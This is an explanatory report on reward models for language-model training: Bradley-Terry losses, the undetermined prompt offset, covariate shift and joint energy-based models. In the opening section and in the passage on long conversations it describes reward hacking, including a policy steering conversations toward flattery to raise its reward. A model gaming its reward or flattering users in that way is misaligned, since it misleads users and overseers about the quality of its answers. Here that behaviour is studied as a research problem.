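# Whether reward models should model the prompt distribution or only preferences

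## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what it leaves out

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number for how good the response is. Most are large language models with an altered last layer. Companies that build chatbots use them to train a language model toward answers people like, because people could not grade every answer the model writes during training.

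That function is learned from comparisons, in which a person, or an AI model standing in for one, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The data indicate which response to prefer for a given prompt, but they contain no training target for how common the prompt is or who tends to send it. Researchers disagree about whether this omission matters. A reward model may become less accurate when the prompts, responses or users change. A language model may also learn to raise its score from the reward model without getting better by the standard the score stands for, a failure known as reward hacking.

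### From comparisons to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a reward model of this kind to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They took 33,000 prompts, some from contractors and the rest from customers, and asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each. Each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs of responses, and each pair, together with its prompt, is a preference pair. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Because the labels are noisy, it makes sense for the reward model to predict the probability that a response is preferred rather than simply pick one.

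The usual formula for that probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, it is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.731, and a lead of 3 gives 0.953.

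Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become probable. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other, the loss on one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

When a reward model scores one response 1 point above another, its loss is 0.31 if people preferred the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they preferred the other. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that most reward models still follow this objective.

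*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a fixed true value. An annotator comparing two responses adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry probability.

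They also point out that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than the older uses. In a chatbot arena, where people compare the answers of two language models and choose the winner, 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons between them, or over 26,000 each on average. In preference data, a response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text. This lets a reward model score new text, but its scores for text far from the training data are extrapolation.

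A network with a scoring layer is an explicit reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that an ordinary language model can also serve as a reward model, an implicit one. Its score for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under that model to its probability under a reference model.

### How developers use the scores

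The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This method doesn't change the language model.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model, now called the policy, writes responses, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. The policy then maximizes

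average reward − β × KL divergence,

with β setting the strength of the penalty. A response that has become four times as probable as before has a log ratio of 1.39, so with β at 0.1 it loses 0.139 points of reward.

The same measure, KL divergence, can be applied to best-of-n sampling, for which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats, so even this mild procedure shifts the distribution of responses away from the language model's original one.

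Both uses compare responses to one prompt at a time. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, does this explicitly by sampling a group of responses to one prompt and standardizing their rewards within the group. But a developer who filters training data by scoring a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeping the top 30% is comparing scores across prompts.

### The prompt offset

Take any function f(x) of the prompt alone and add it to the reward, giving a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

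r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 1) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.731. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.731, because a factor of exp 100 cancels. Two reward models that differ only by a constant added to every reward for a given prompt therefore predict the same preference for every pair and have the same loss, so they cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons within a prompt.

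The quantity f(x) is the prompt offset. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ only by such an offset as equivalent, call this ambiguity well known, and prove that the offset also cancels in policy training. This report calls the part of a score that depends only on the response the prompt-free reward. For example, if a reward model adds a bonus for length regardless of the prompt, the longer response gets a larger bonus, so the bonus does not cancel and comparisons can reveal it.

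The same ambiguity is harmless in sport. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the model as identifiable "only up to an additive constant", so adding 100 to every team's rating changes no prediction. A league has just one such constant. Preference data compare responses only with other responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is like a separate league with its own free constant. Recentring the scores does not help much. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, and Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average to zero. Each procedure fixes one number for the whole reward model and does not change how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's.

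Suppose two responses to prompt A have rewards 2 and 1, and two responses to prompt B have rewards 3 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-reward responses of the four keeps the better response to each prompt. Adding 100 to both rewards under A leaves every choice within a prompt unchanged, but the developer now keeps both responses to A and discards the better response to B.

Several changes to training would constrain the offset. Sun and colleagues observe that their theory doesn't require the two responses in a comparison to share a prompt, and comparisons between prompts would put their rewards on a common scale. Another option is to penalize the squared sum of the rewards, a method that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to Eisenstein and colleagues. The penalty is smallest when the two rewards in a pair sum to zero, as with 0.5 and −0.5, so it sets the offset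 by convention. A third option is to fit human ratings directly. If people rated the responses to a prompt at 3 out of 4 on average, adding 100 to all the model's rewards would produce a very large error, so training moves the offset toward the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove this difference between comparison and rating losses in *Poolwise*.

None of these remedies teaches the model how often a prompt occurs. Prompt frequency affects the ordinary loss only as a weight, because the loss is an average over the training data and common prompts appear in it more often. If a network is flexible enough to fit every prompt, this weighting makes no difference, because the best reward difference at each prompt is the log odds of the preference there, however often the prompt appears. In a real network with limited capacity and data, frequency influences where the model is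 accurate, but the score need not encode frequency.

Comparisons do not determine the offset f(x), but a trained network still produces some offset for each prompt, and these offsets are not random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and averaged the rewards. For one of the reward models they tried, a linear model given only the prompt explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in those averages on new prompts. They speculate that seeing many prompts with few responses each pushes the network toward a single scale. However, an average reward depends on both the offset and how well the language model handles the prompt, so the result does not isolate f(x).

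Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compare reward models with human ratings of the same responses. On the dataset HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for between 34% and 64% of the variance in the scores of six reward models, but about 0% of the variance in the human ratings. Much of the difference in average scores between prompts therefore did not reflect how people rated the answers.

The offset can carry useful information about quality when responses to different prompts are compared. On an older dataset, HelpSteer, people's ratings do differ from prompt to prompt. There the same researchers subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to its prompt, then kept the top 30%. This made the kept responses less helpful for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They also trained matched models of 1.7 billion parameters.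 The one that learned each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the one that learned only differences within a prompt, although the second was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). Neither experiment measured how common a prompt is, which is a separate matter from quality.

### What "modelling the distribution" can mean

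Proposals to extend reward models beyond preferences often call for modelling "the distribution" or "the data", which could mean at least five different quantities. The table illustrates them with a user who asks "What is the capital of France?" and gets the response "Paris".

| Quantity | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) | Which prompts occur | How often users send this question |
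| p(y given x) | Which responses follow a prompt | How often the answer to this question is "Paris" |
| p(x given y) | Which prompt a response answers | How likely it is that "Paris" answers this question and not "Where is the Louvre?" |
| p(x, y) | Prompts and responses together | How often this whole exchange occurs |
| p(u given x) | Which users ask | How likely it is that the sender is a schoolchild |

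The rules of probability relate the first four. If the question makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts and "Paris" follows it 90% of the time, the exchange has probability p(x, y) = 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. If "Paris" is the response to 3 in 1,000 prompts of any kind, then p(x given y) = 0.0009 / 0.003 = 0.3. The other three can therefore be calculated from a model of p(x, y), called a joint model. A joint model contains nothing about the user unless the data record who asked. None of the five is a preference, because a common answer can be bad and a rare prompt can get an excellent reply.

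The literature often conflates these quantities, partly because methods have names that are broader than what they do. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, first train their "generative foundation reward model" on prompts and responses without preference labels. The loss in this stage is the log probability of two responses given the prompt, so the model learns p(y given x) and not p(x), although the description can sound like learning the whole data distribution.

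The term "energy-based" causes similar confusion. An energy-based model gives every input an unnormalized score whose exponential is proportional to the input's probability: p(x) = exp s(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp s over all possible inputs. For text, that sum is too large to compute, and much of the work in this area goes into avoiding it. An energy-based model could describe the distribution of prompts, but *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) uses one to describe which rewards are plausible given a reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response. Its results therefore don't show whether reward models should also model the prompt distribution.

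### When prompts, responses or users change

Arguments for modelling any of these distributions usually start from the fact that the distributions change between training and use. A prompt shift is a change in what people ask, as when a company collects comparisons on cooking questions and then offers its assistant for tax questions. A response shift is a change in the answers, though the questions may stay the same. For example, labellers compared single paragraphs, but the assistant now writes three pages with headings. A user shift is a change in the people who ask and judge. If office workers supplied the comparisons and a school then adopts the assistant, the best answer to "How does a vaccine work?" changes even though the prompt is the same.

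Here, "prompt shift" means a change in the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use the term for the offset f(x), a shift in the scores.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that training the policy causes response shift. The harder an algorithm pushes the policy toward high scores, the more often the policy writes responses unlike the ones that people compared. Prompt shift, by contrast, can happen even when the policy doesn't change.

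In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound a reward model's average error in use by its root-mean-square error on its training data multiplied by a coefficient for how far the inputs have shifted. That coefficient is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy's responses. The prompt factor is the square root of the average, over training prompts, of (frequency in use / frequency in training)². Suppose coding questions rise from 10% of prompts to 40% and the other prompts keep their relative proportions. The average is 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × (2/3)² = 2, and its square root is 1.41, so the change in prompts raises the bound by 41%. If a kind of prompt seen in use never appeared in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

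This is an upper bound on the error, and a reward model may do much better. The bound also measures error on an absolute scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt offset would count as error even where it changes no decision.

That formula has no separate term for user shift. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) defines user shift, for chatbots that play characters, as a change in the distribution of user personas. With reward models, the people who judge responses are also often not the people who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues kept the users in their test data separate from those in their training data, but they hired contractors to judge the responses. They acknowledge that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the user wanted.

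A developer who cannot prevent a shift may still want to detect it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. A detector scores how unusual each input is, and a standard measure of its quality is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unusual input higher than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, used a reward model's outputs to detect unfamiliar text. They computed an "energy score", −log(exp r₁ + exp r₂), from the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two responses to a prompt, and took a high score as a sign that the text was unfamiliar. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a score of −2.3, while rewards of 102 and 101, which express the same preference, give −102.3. The score therefore depends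 on the prompt offset, which comparisons leave undetermined. It also depends on the responses, because two strange responses to a familiar prompt can both get low rewards, which raises the score even though the offset has not changed. The detector reached an AUROC of about 73% when LeVine and colleagues translated only the responses from English into other languages, and 63% when they translated only the prompts.

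This leads to three positions. The first is that a reward model should predict only preferences, because choosing among responses to a given prompt requires only the differences between their rewards. The second is that it should model prompts and responses jointly. It could then use the free offset, which comparisons don't determine, to store how common a prompt is and so distinguish familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. The third is that developers should keep the preference-only reward model and add a separate detector that flags inputs where its scores are unreliable.

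## The case for modelling preferences only

The case for leaving prompt frequency out of a reward model starts with the probability of the data. If c is the label that marks the preferred response, the probability of a preference pair factors into

p(x, y₁, y₂, c) = p(x) × p(y₁, y₂ given x) × p(c given x, y₁, y₂).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of three terms. If separate networks model the prompts and the preferences, the prompt network's parameters appear only in the first term and the preference network's only in the last. Maximizing the whole sum then gives the same reward model as maximizing the last term alone. Extra unlabelled prompts would improve the estimate of p(x) without changing the rewards.

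Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, gave a general reason to doubt that p(x) contains information about preferences that a single model of both could use. They separate problems in which the label causes the input from problems in which the input causes the label. Handwriting recognition is of the first kind, because a writer decides on a 7 and then draws it. Images of 7s therefore cluster together, and unlabelled images help to locate the cluster. For the second kind, they assume that the distribution of inputs carries no information about how inputs lead to labels. Under that assumption, as *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explains, unlabelled inputs should not improve predictions of the label. Preference data seem to belong to the second kind of problem, since a judge reads the prompt and both responses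 and then chooses.

Real reward models don't keep the factors separate, though. They start as language models, and the parameters that learned to predict text also help to compute the reward, so unlabelled text can improve the features that the reward depends on. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), for example, describes a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses. Policies trained this way learned faster and did better on an evaluation dataset. A defender of preference-only training can accept this result, because it suggests that adapting to the new responses improved the network's representation of them, and that doesn't require the reward to encode how often any prompt occurs.

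### When prompts change but judgements do not

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the input, unchanged. A reward model faces covariate shift when users send different prompts but people would still judge any pair of responses the same way.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) worked out how best to train a model when data are plentiful but inputs are distributed differently in training and in use. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probability of every label at every input, the model is correctly specified and ordinary training is optimal. Otherwise, the model is misspecified, and the best approach is to weight each training example by how common its input is in use divided by how common it was in training.

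Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that, at any single input, the expected loss of a candidate model exceeds that of the true model by the KL divergence between their predictions, which is never negative. The true model is therefore best at every input, common or rare. If the model is misspecified, reducing errors at some inputs means accepting larger errors at others, and the best balance depends on which inputs are common.

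Suppose people prefer the longer answer 90% of the time on prompts of type A, such as requests for explanations, and 20% of the time on type B, such as requests for a single fact. Suppose also that a scorer's only input is which answer is longer. If 80% of its training prompts are of type A, it learns that people prefer the longer answer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so it always ranks the longer answer higher. If only 20% are of type A and people's preferences stay the same, it learns a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 and always ranks the longer answer lower.

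Another scorer takes the prompt type as an input and learns 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B from either mix. The table gives the share of human choices that each scorer predicts correctly. It includes a length-only scorer trained on the first mix with Shimodaira's weights, which are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for each A comparison and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for each B comparison.

| Scorer | Ranks higher | Correct when 80% of prompts are A | Correct when 20% of prompts are A |
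|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Longer answer | 76% | 34% |
| Length only, weighted for the new mix | Shorter answer | 24% | 66% |
| Length and prompt type | Longer on A, shorter on B | 88% | 82% |

Knowing how common each type is raises the accuracy of the scorer that cannot read the prompt from 34% to 66% on the new mix. But the scorer that reads the prompt reaches 82% without any information about frequency and without retraining when the mix changes. Its accuracy drops from 88% to 82% because people are less consistent on type B and no scorer could do better there, not because it fails to generalize.

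Shimodaira's result applies as the amount of data grows without limit. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to limited data. With n training examples, the paper bounds the extra loss in use by a quantity proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n, up to a logarithmic factor. The matrix I_S measures how much the training inputs reveal about each parameter, and I_T measures how much each parameter matters for the inputs in use. In the paper's linear regression example with 100 features, the trace is 100 if the inputs don't shift. If the average input moves a distance of 10, the trace is 100 + 10² = 200, so the same guarantee takes about twice as many examples.

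They also prove that no other method can beat ordinary training by more than a constant factor. The proof treats the two input distributions as fixed in advance, so it applies even to methods that use exact knowledge of both. The result covers logistic regression, which is equivalent to Bradley-Terry training of a linear scoring layer on fixed features. Weighting can even be harmful in this setting, because it requires bounded frequency ratios and gives a weaker guarantee.

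Under misspecification the same paper shows that ordinary training can settle on the wrong answer however much data it gets, while weighted training finds the best available one. Yet the weights don't always involve the prompt distribution. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat reward hacking as covariate shift under misspecification, caused by the policy's changing responses. They retrain the reward model on its original comparisons, with each pair weighted by

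(new probability of y⁺ given x × new probability of y⁻ given x) / (old probability of y⁺ given x × old probability of y⁻ given x).

The prompt frequency p(x) would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels as long as the prompts stay the same. The remaining terms all come from the two language models. If the prompts changed too, the ratio of new to old prompt frequency would stay in the formula, but a developer could apply that ratio during training without building p(x) into the reward.

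In their main experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% after training with the correction. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. To limit noise, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each round. In a single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6%, moving the reference point alone scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%.

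### Why the offset rarely matters to a policy

A supporter of joint modelling might answer that comparisons leave the offset f(x) free, so a reward model could use it to store p(x). For policy training, any such information would be wasted. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model is

π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

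where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator by exp(f(x) / β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

For example, take β = 0.5 and a prompt with two possible responses. The reference model gives the worse one a probability of 0.8 and the better one 0.2, and their rewards are 1 and 2. The numerators are 0.8 × exp 2 = 5.9 and 0.2 × exp 4 = 10.9, so the optimal policy gives the better response with probability 10.9 / 16.8 = 0.65. Rewards of 101 and 102 multiply both numerators by exp 200, so the probability is still 0.65. This is because the offset only adds the average of f(x) over prompts to the objective, and the policy cannot change that average if it doesn't affect which prompts it receives. Best-of-n selection is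 unaffected too, because adding the same number to all n scores doesn't change which response scores highest.

Rafailov and colleagues note that leaving the offset uncorrected may make training updates very noisy, even though it doesn't change the optimum. Suppose a policy gives each of two responses with probability 0.5, and one parameter makes the first more likely. If the rewards are 2 and 1, sampling the first response pushes the parameter up by 1 and sampling the second pushes it down by 0.5. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the pushes to 51 up and 50.5 down. The average is 0.25 up in both cases, but estimating it takes far more samples in the second. GRPO avoids the problem by standardizing rewards within each prompt. PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, usually trains a second network to estimate the average reward for each prompt, which can be hard to do well.

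The cancellation does not fully hold in long conversations. The prompt for a fourth reply contains the first three replies, so the policy influences its later prompts. If f(x) is high for conversations full of flattery, a policy that maximizes total reward over a conversation can increase that reward by steering the conversation towards flattery.

Outside policy training, the offset matters when developers filter data across prompts or compare a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a chatbot shows an answer only if its reward is above zero. If two responses to a prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, both pass. Subtracting 3 from each would block both without changing the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability, and recommends calibrating such scores before using them to block unsafe answers or to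 decide which model should handle a request.

Such uses need information that a preference pair doesn't contain. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses human votes in which people compared answers from two language models and could also reject both. They chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time. A preference pair can't record that judgement because it only marks one response as better, and p(x) can't record it either. A developer who wants to withhold bad answers needs quality ratings. These are still human judgements of responses, and the developer can collect them without modelling how often each question comes up.

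### What the argument requires

The results on covariate shift depend on correct specification, and a reward model can fail this requirement even if its network is large enough to fit any function. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. If B is by far the most common response in the data, most comparisons are between B and either A or C. The best fit then scores A about 1.39 above B and C about 1.39 below B, which ranks A over C although people prefer C. If C is the most common instead, the best fit ranks B first and A last. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever Bradley-Terry cannot fit the preferences, the best reward model depends on which responses the data contain.

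Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are "approximately" well specified. That is plausible for the network, but their theorem concerns models with a fixed set of parameters and plenty of data to estimate them. They also cite a proof that ordinary training is suboptimal under covariate shift for some more flexible, kernel-based models. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that systematic studies were missing for large, flexible models that are still misspecified. Reward models may well belong to that group.

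The argument also requires overlap, meaning that training must include the kinds of prompts and responses that occur in use. In the length example, a scorer trained on 1,000 comparisons gets 200 on type B if B makes up 20% of the prompts, which is plenty. If B makes up 0.5%, it gets only five, and there is a 6% chance that the longer answer wins at least three of them, in which case the scorer learns the wrong rule for B. With no B prompts at all, its behaviour on B depends on how the network extrapolates.

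Features of responses must also vary separately. If every accurate answer in the data is also polite, comparisons can't show which quality people were rewarding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) finds that such strong correlations can cause "catastrophic overfitting", and recommends collecting comparisons that vary one feature at a time. Sun and colleagues conclude from their theory that the compared responses should also be fairly close in reward. A preference probability of 99% implies a reward difference of 4.6, and one of 99.9% implies 6.9, so a tiny error in a probability near 0% or 100% becomes a large error in the reward.

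Finally, there must be no unrecorded differences between users that affect both what they ask and which answers they prefer. Otherwise a change in who is asking can change the right answer to the same prompt.

### Broader preference data as the remedy

Overlap depends on the data, so the natural remedy for poor generalization is to collect more varied comparisons and keep the training objective as it is. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models from Skywork AI. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained on these with the Bradley-Terry loss alone. Their version based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for the company's earlier reward model of the same size. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether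 a model judges substance over style, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%.

These gains are large, but variety may not have caused them, because the new data were also more numerous and better labelled. Careful labelling mattered. In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs without checking their labels did not improve on the starting model, which had been trained on a small, carefully chosen set. In a separate test of one round of labelling, filtering the new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, compared with 3.2 points when people checked labels using search engines and other tools.

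Liu and colleagues selected some of the training data by finding human-checked pairs that the current reward model ranked wrongly or with little confidence, then fetching similar pairs from the pool for labelling. For each human-checked pair, they fetched eight similar pairs if the model was wrong and two if it gave the correct choice a probability of 0.75. They judged similarity by the text of the prompt and notes about the task. The prompts the model handled badly therefore influenced which pairs entered the training set, but the reward model still learned only preferences.

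A newer benchmark gives reason to doubt that more data of this kind is enough. For each of the 1,097 tasks in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that only one of the responses suits. For example, one prompt about armed robbery requests a precise legal definition, and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Because the candidates are the same for all four prompts, a scorer that ignored the prompt would pick the right response exactly 25% of the time and rank pairs correctly 50% of the time.

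The earlier Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B ranked 64.7% of these pairs correctly and its successor 68.0%, a gain of 3.3 points, compared with 16.7 on the seven older benchmarks. Accuracy at picking the best of four rose from 42.1% to 46.6%. The best explicit reward model that Zhou and Li tested, another member of the V2 family, reached 70.0% on pairs and 49.2% on picking the best of four. Since language models wrote all the prompts and responses, results on real users' requests could differ. Still, the length example worked only because the scorer took full account of the prompt, and reward models do this only partly even after training on 26 million pairs.

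## The case for modelling prompts and responses together

A joint model would store how common each prompt is in the free offset f(x), so one network could both rank responses and flag unfamiliar prompts. It could also learn from prompts without comparisons, which are much cheaper to collect. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers have built such models and measured their advantages and disadvantages.

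### A density inside a classifier

An image classifier computes a number s_k(x), called a logit, for each class k that an image x might belong to. It turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

p(k given x) = exp s_k(x) / Σ_j exp s_j(x).

Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, just as a prompt offset changes nothing under the Bradley-Terry model. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this spare freedom to build a joint energy-based model (JEM) of images and labels. It defines

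p(x, k) = exp s_k(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp s_k(x) over all classes and all possible images. Summing over the classes alone gives the probability of the image:

log p(x) = log Σ_k exp s_k(x) − log Z.

If an image has logits of 2 and 1 for two classes, the first class has a probability of 0.731. Adding 3 to both logits leaves that probability unchanged but makes the image about 20 times (exp 3) as probable relative to every other image.

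Since log p(x, k) = log p(k given x) + log p(x), training has two parts. Learning p(k given x) is ordinary classification. Learning p(x) requires raising log Σ_k exp s_k(x) on real images while keeping Z down, and Z covers more images than any computer could list. JEM's training therefore searches for images whose probability is too high. It starts from one of 10,000 stored earlier attempts, or from random noise 5% of the time, and changes the pixels in 20 small steps that mostly move toward higher probability. It then lowers the probability of the result and raises that of a real image. Each of the 20 steps takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

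On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier. Most of that gap came from Grathwohl and colleagues' removal of batch normalization, a standard component that steadies training, rather than from the joint training. Removing it alone lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, JEM reached 72.2%, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary classifier of the same design.

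In return, JEM's confidence on CIFAR-100 matched its accuracy almost exactly, whereas the ordinary classifier was badly overconfident. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels were also less likely to make JEM misclassify an image.

Its density was less useful for spotting unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC of several scores for models trained on CIFAR-10. "Confidence" means the probability of the most likely class.

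| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's confidence | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| JEM's confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| JEM's density, p(x) | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| How steeply JEM's log density changes around the image | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| Density from Glow, a purely generative model | 5% | 55% | 57% |

Glow's 5% means that it almost always rated photos of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photo it was trained on. JEM's density avoided that failure, but it was much worse at detecting house numbers than the confidence of an ordinary classifier, which doesn't model density. An image can have a high density and still lie in a region so small that real samples almost never fall there, which is why Grathwohl and colleagues also tried using the steepness of the density. These results are a warning for reward models, because detecting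 unfamiliar prompts is a main reason for storing log p(x) in the offset.

Training also regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart it with different settings. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) fixed much of this. It used an optimizer that favours parameter settings where small changes do not raise the loss much, and it left cropped and padded images out of the density term. It also built on an intermediate version, JEM++, which had made batch normalization possible again. The new model reached between 95.5% and 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of pixel steps, while an ordinary classifier reached 96.2%. The new model also trained more stably and, with five steps, generated far more realistic images.

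But the new optimizer also helps ordinary classifiers. With it, the ordinary classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the best joint model reached 77.3%, while the ordinary classifier reached 81.3% without the new optimizer and 83.4% with it. Joint training therefore lowered accuracy somewhat, and by more on the harder dataset.

### The joint reward objective

To carry the idea over to reward models, replace the image with a prompt, the class with a response and the logit with a reward:

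p(x, y) = exp r(x, y) / Z and p(x) = Σ_y exp r(x, y) / Z.

The sum in p(x) covers all responses to the prompt, and Z covers all prompts and all responses. (The energy score that LeVine and colleagues used as a detector is minus the log of the sum in p(x), with only two responses included.) Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that a joint model and a conditional model can share one scoring function and differ only in what they divide by. Dividing exp r(x, y) by Z gives p(x, y), and dividing it by the sum over responses to the same prompt gives p(y given x).

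A joint reward objective adds a term for the prompt to the usual loss on a preference pair:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − λ log p(x).

λ is the weight of the new term, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. A prompt without comparisons contributes only the new term.

In the filtering example, the two responses have rewards of 2 and 1 under prompt A, and 3 and 0 under prompt B. If no other prompts or responses exist, the sums of exp r are 10.1 for A and 21.1 for B, so the model gives A a probability of 10.1 / 31.2 = 32%. If A really makes up 90% of prompts, training can add 2.93 to both of A's rewards, making them 4.93 and 3.93. This raises the sum for A to 189 and its probability to 90%, without changing any predicted preference. A flexible enough model can therefore combine any set of preferences with any prompt frequencies.

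The drawback is that each prompt has only one offset. The worse response to A now scores 3.93 and the better response to B scores only 3, so storing frequency in the offset would make the scores less useful for filtering responses across prompts.

Other researchers want the offset to represent quality instead. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained it to match each prompt's average rating and, as a control, repeated the training with the averages shuffled among prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on the correct averages selected responses rated 0.111 points higher than the model trained on shuffled ones, and its lead over the model trained without averages was about the same. This suggests that the offset has to contain the right information for the decision, and that fixing it to some definite value is not enough.

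Their results also show that training the offset can affect rankings within a prompt, because the same parameters compute both. The correct averages slightly reduced pair accuracy on HelpSteer, but on HelpSteer2 it was 68.1% with correct averages, 66.4% with shuffled ones and 65.0% with none. Training a joint model to predict prompt frequency might likewise help or hurt its rankings, and the algebra does not determine which.

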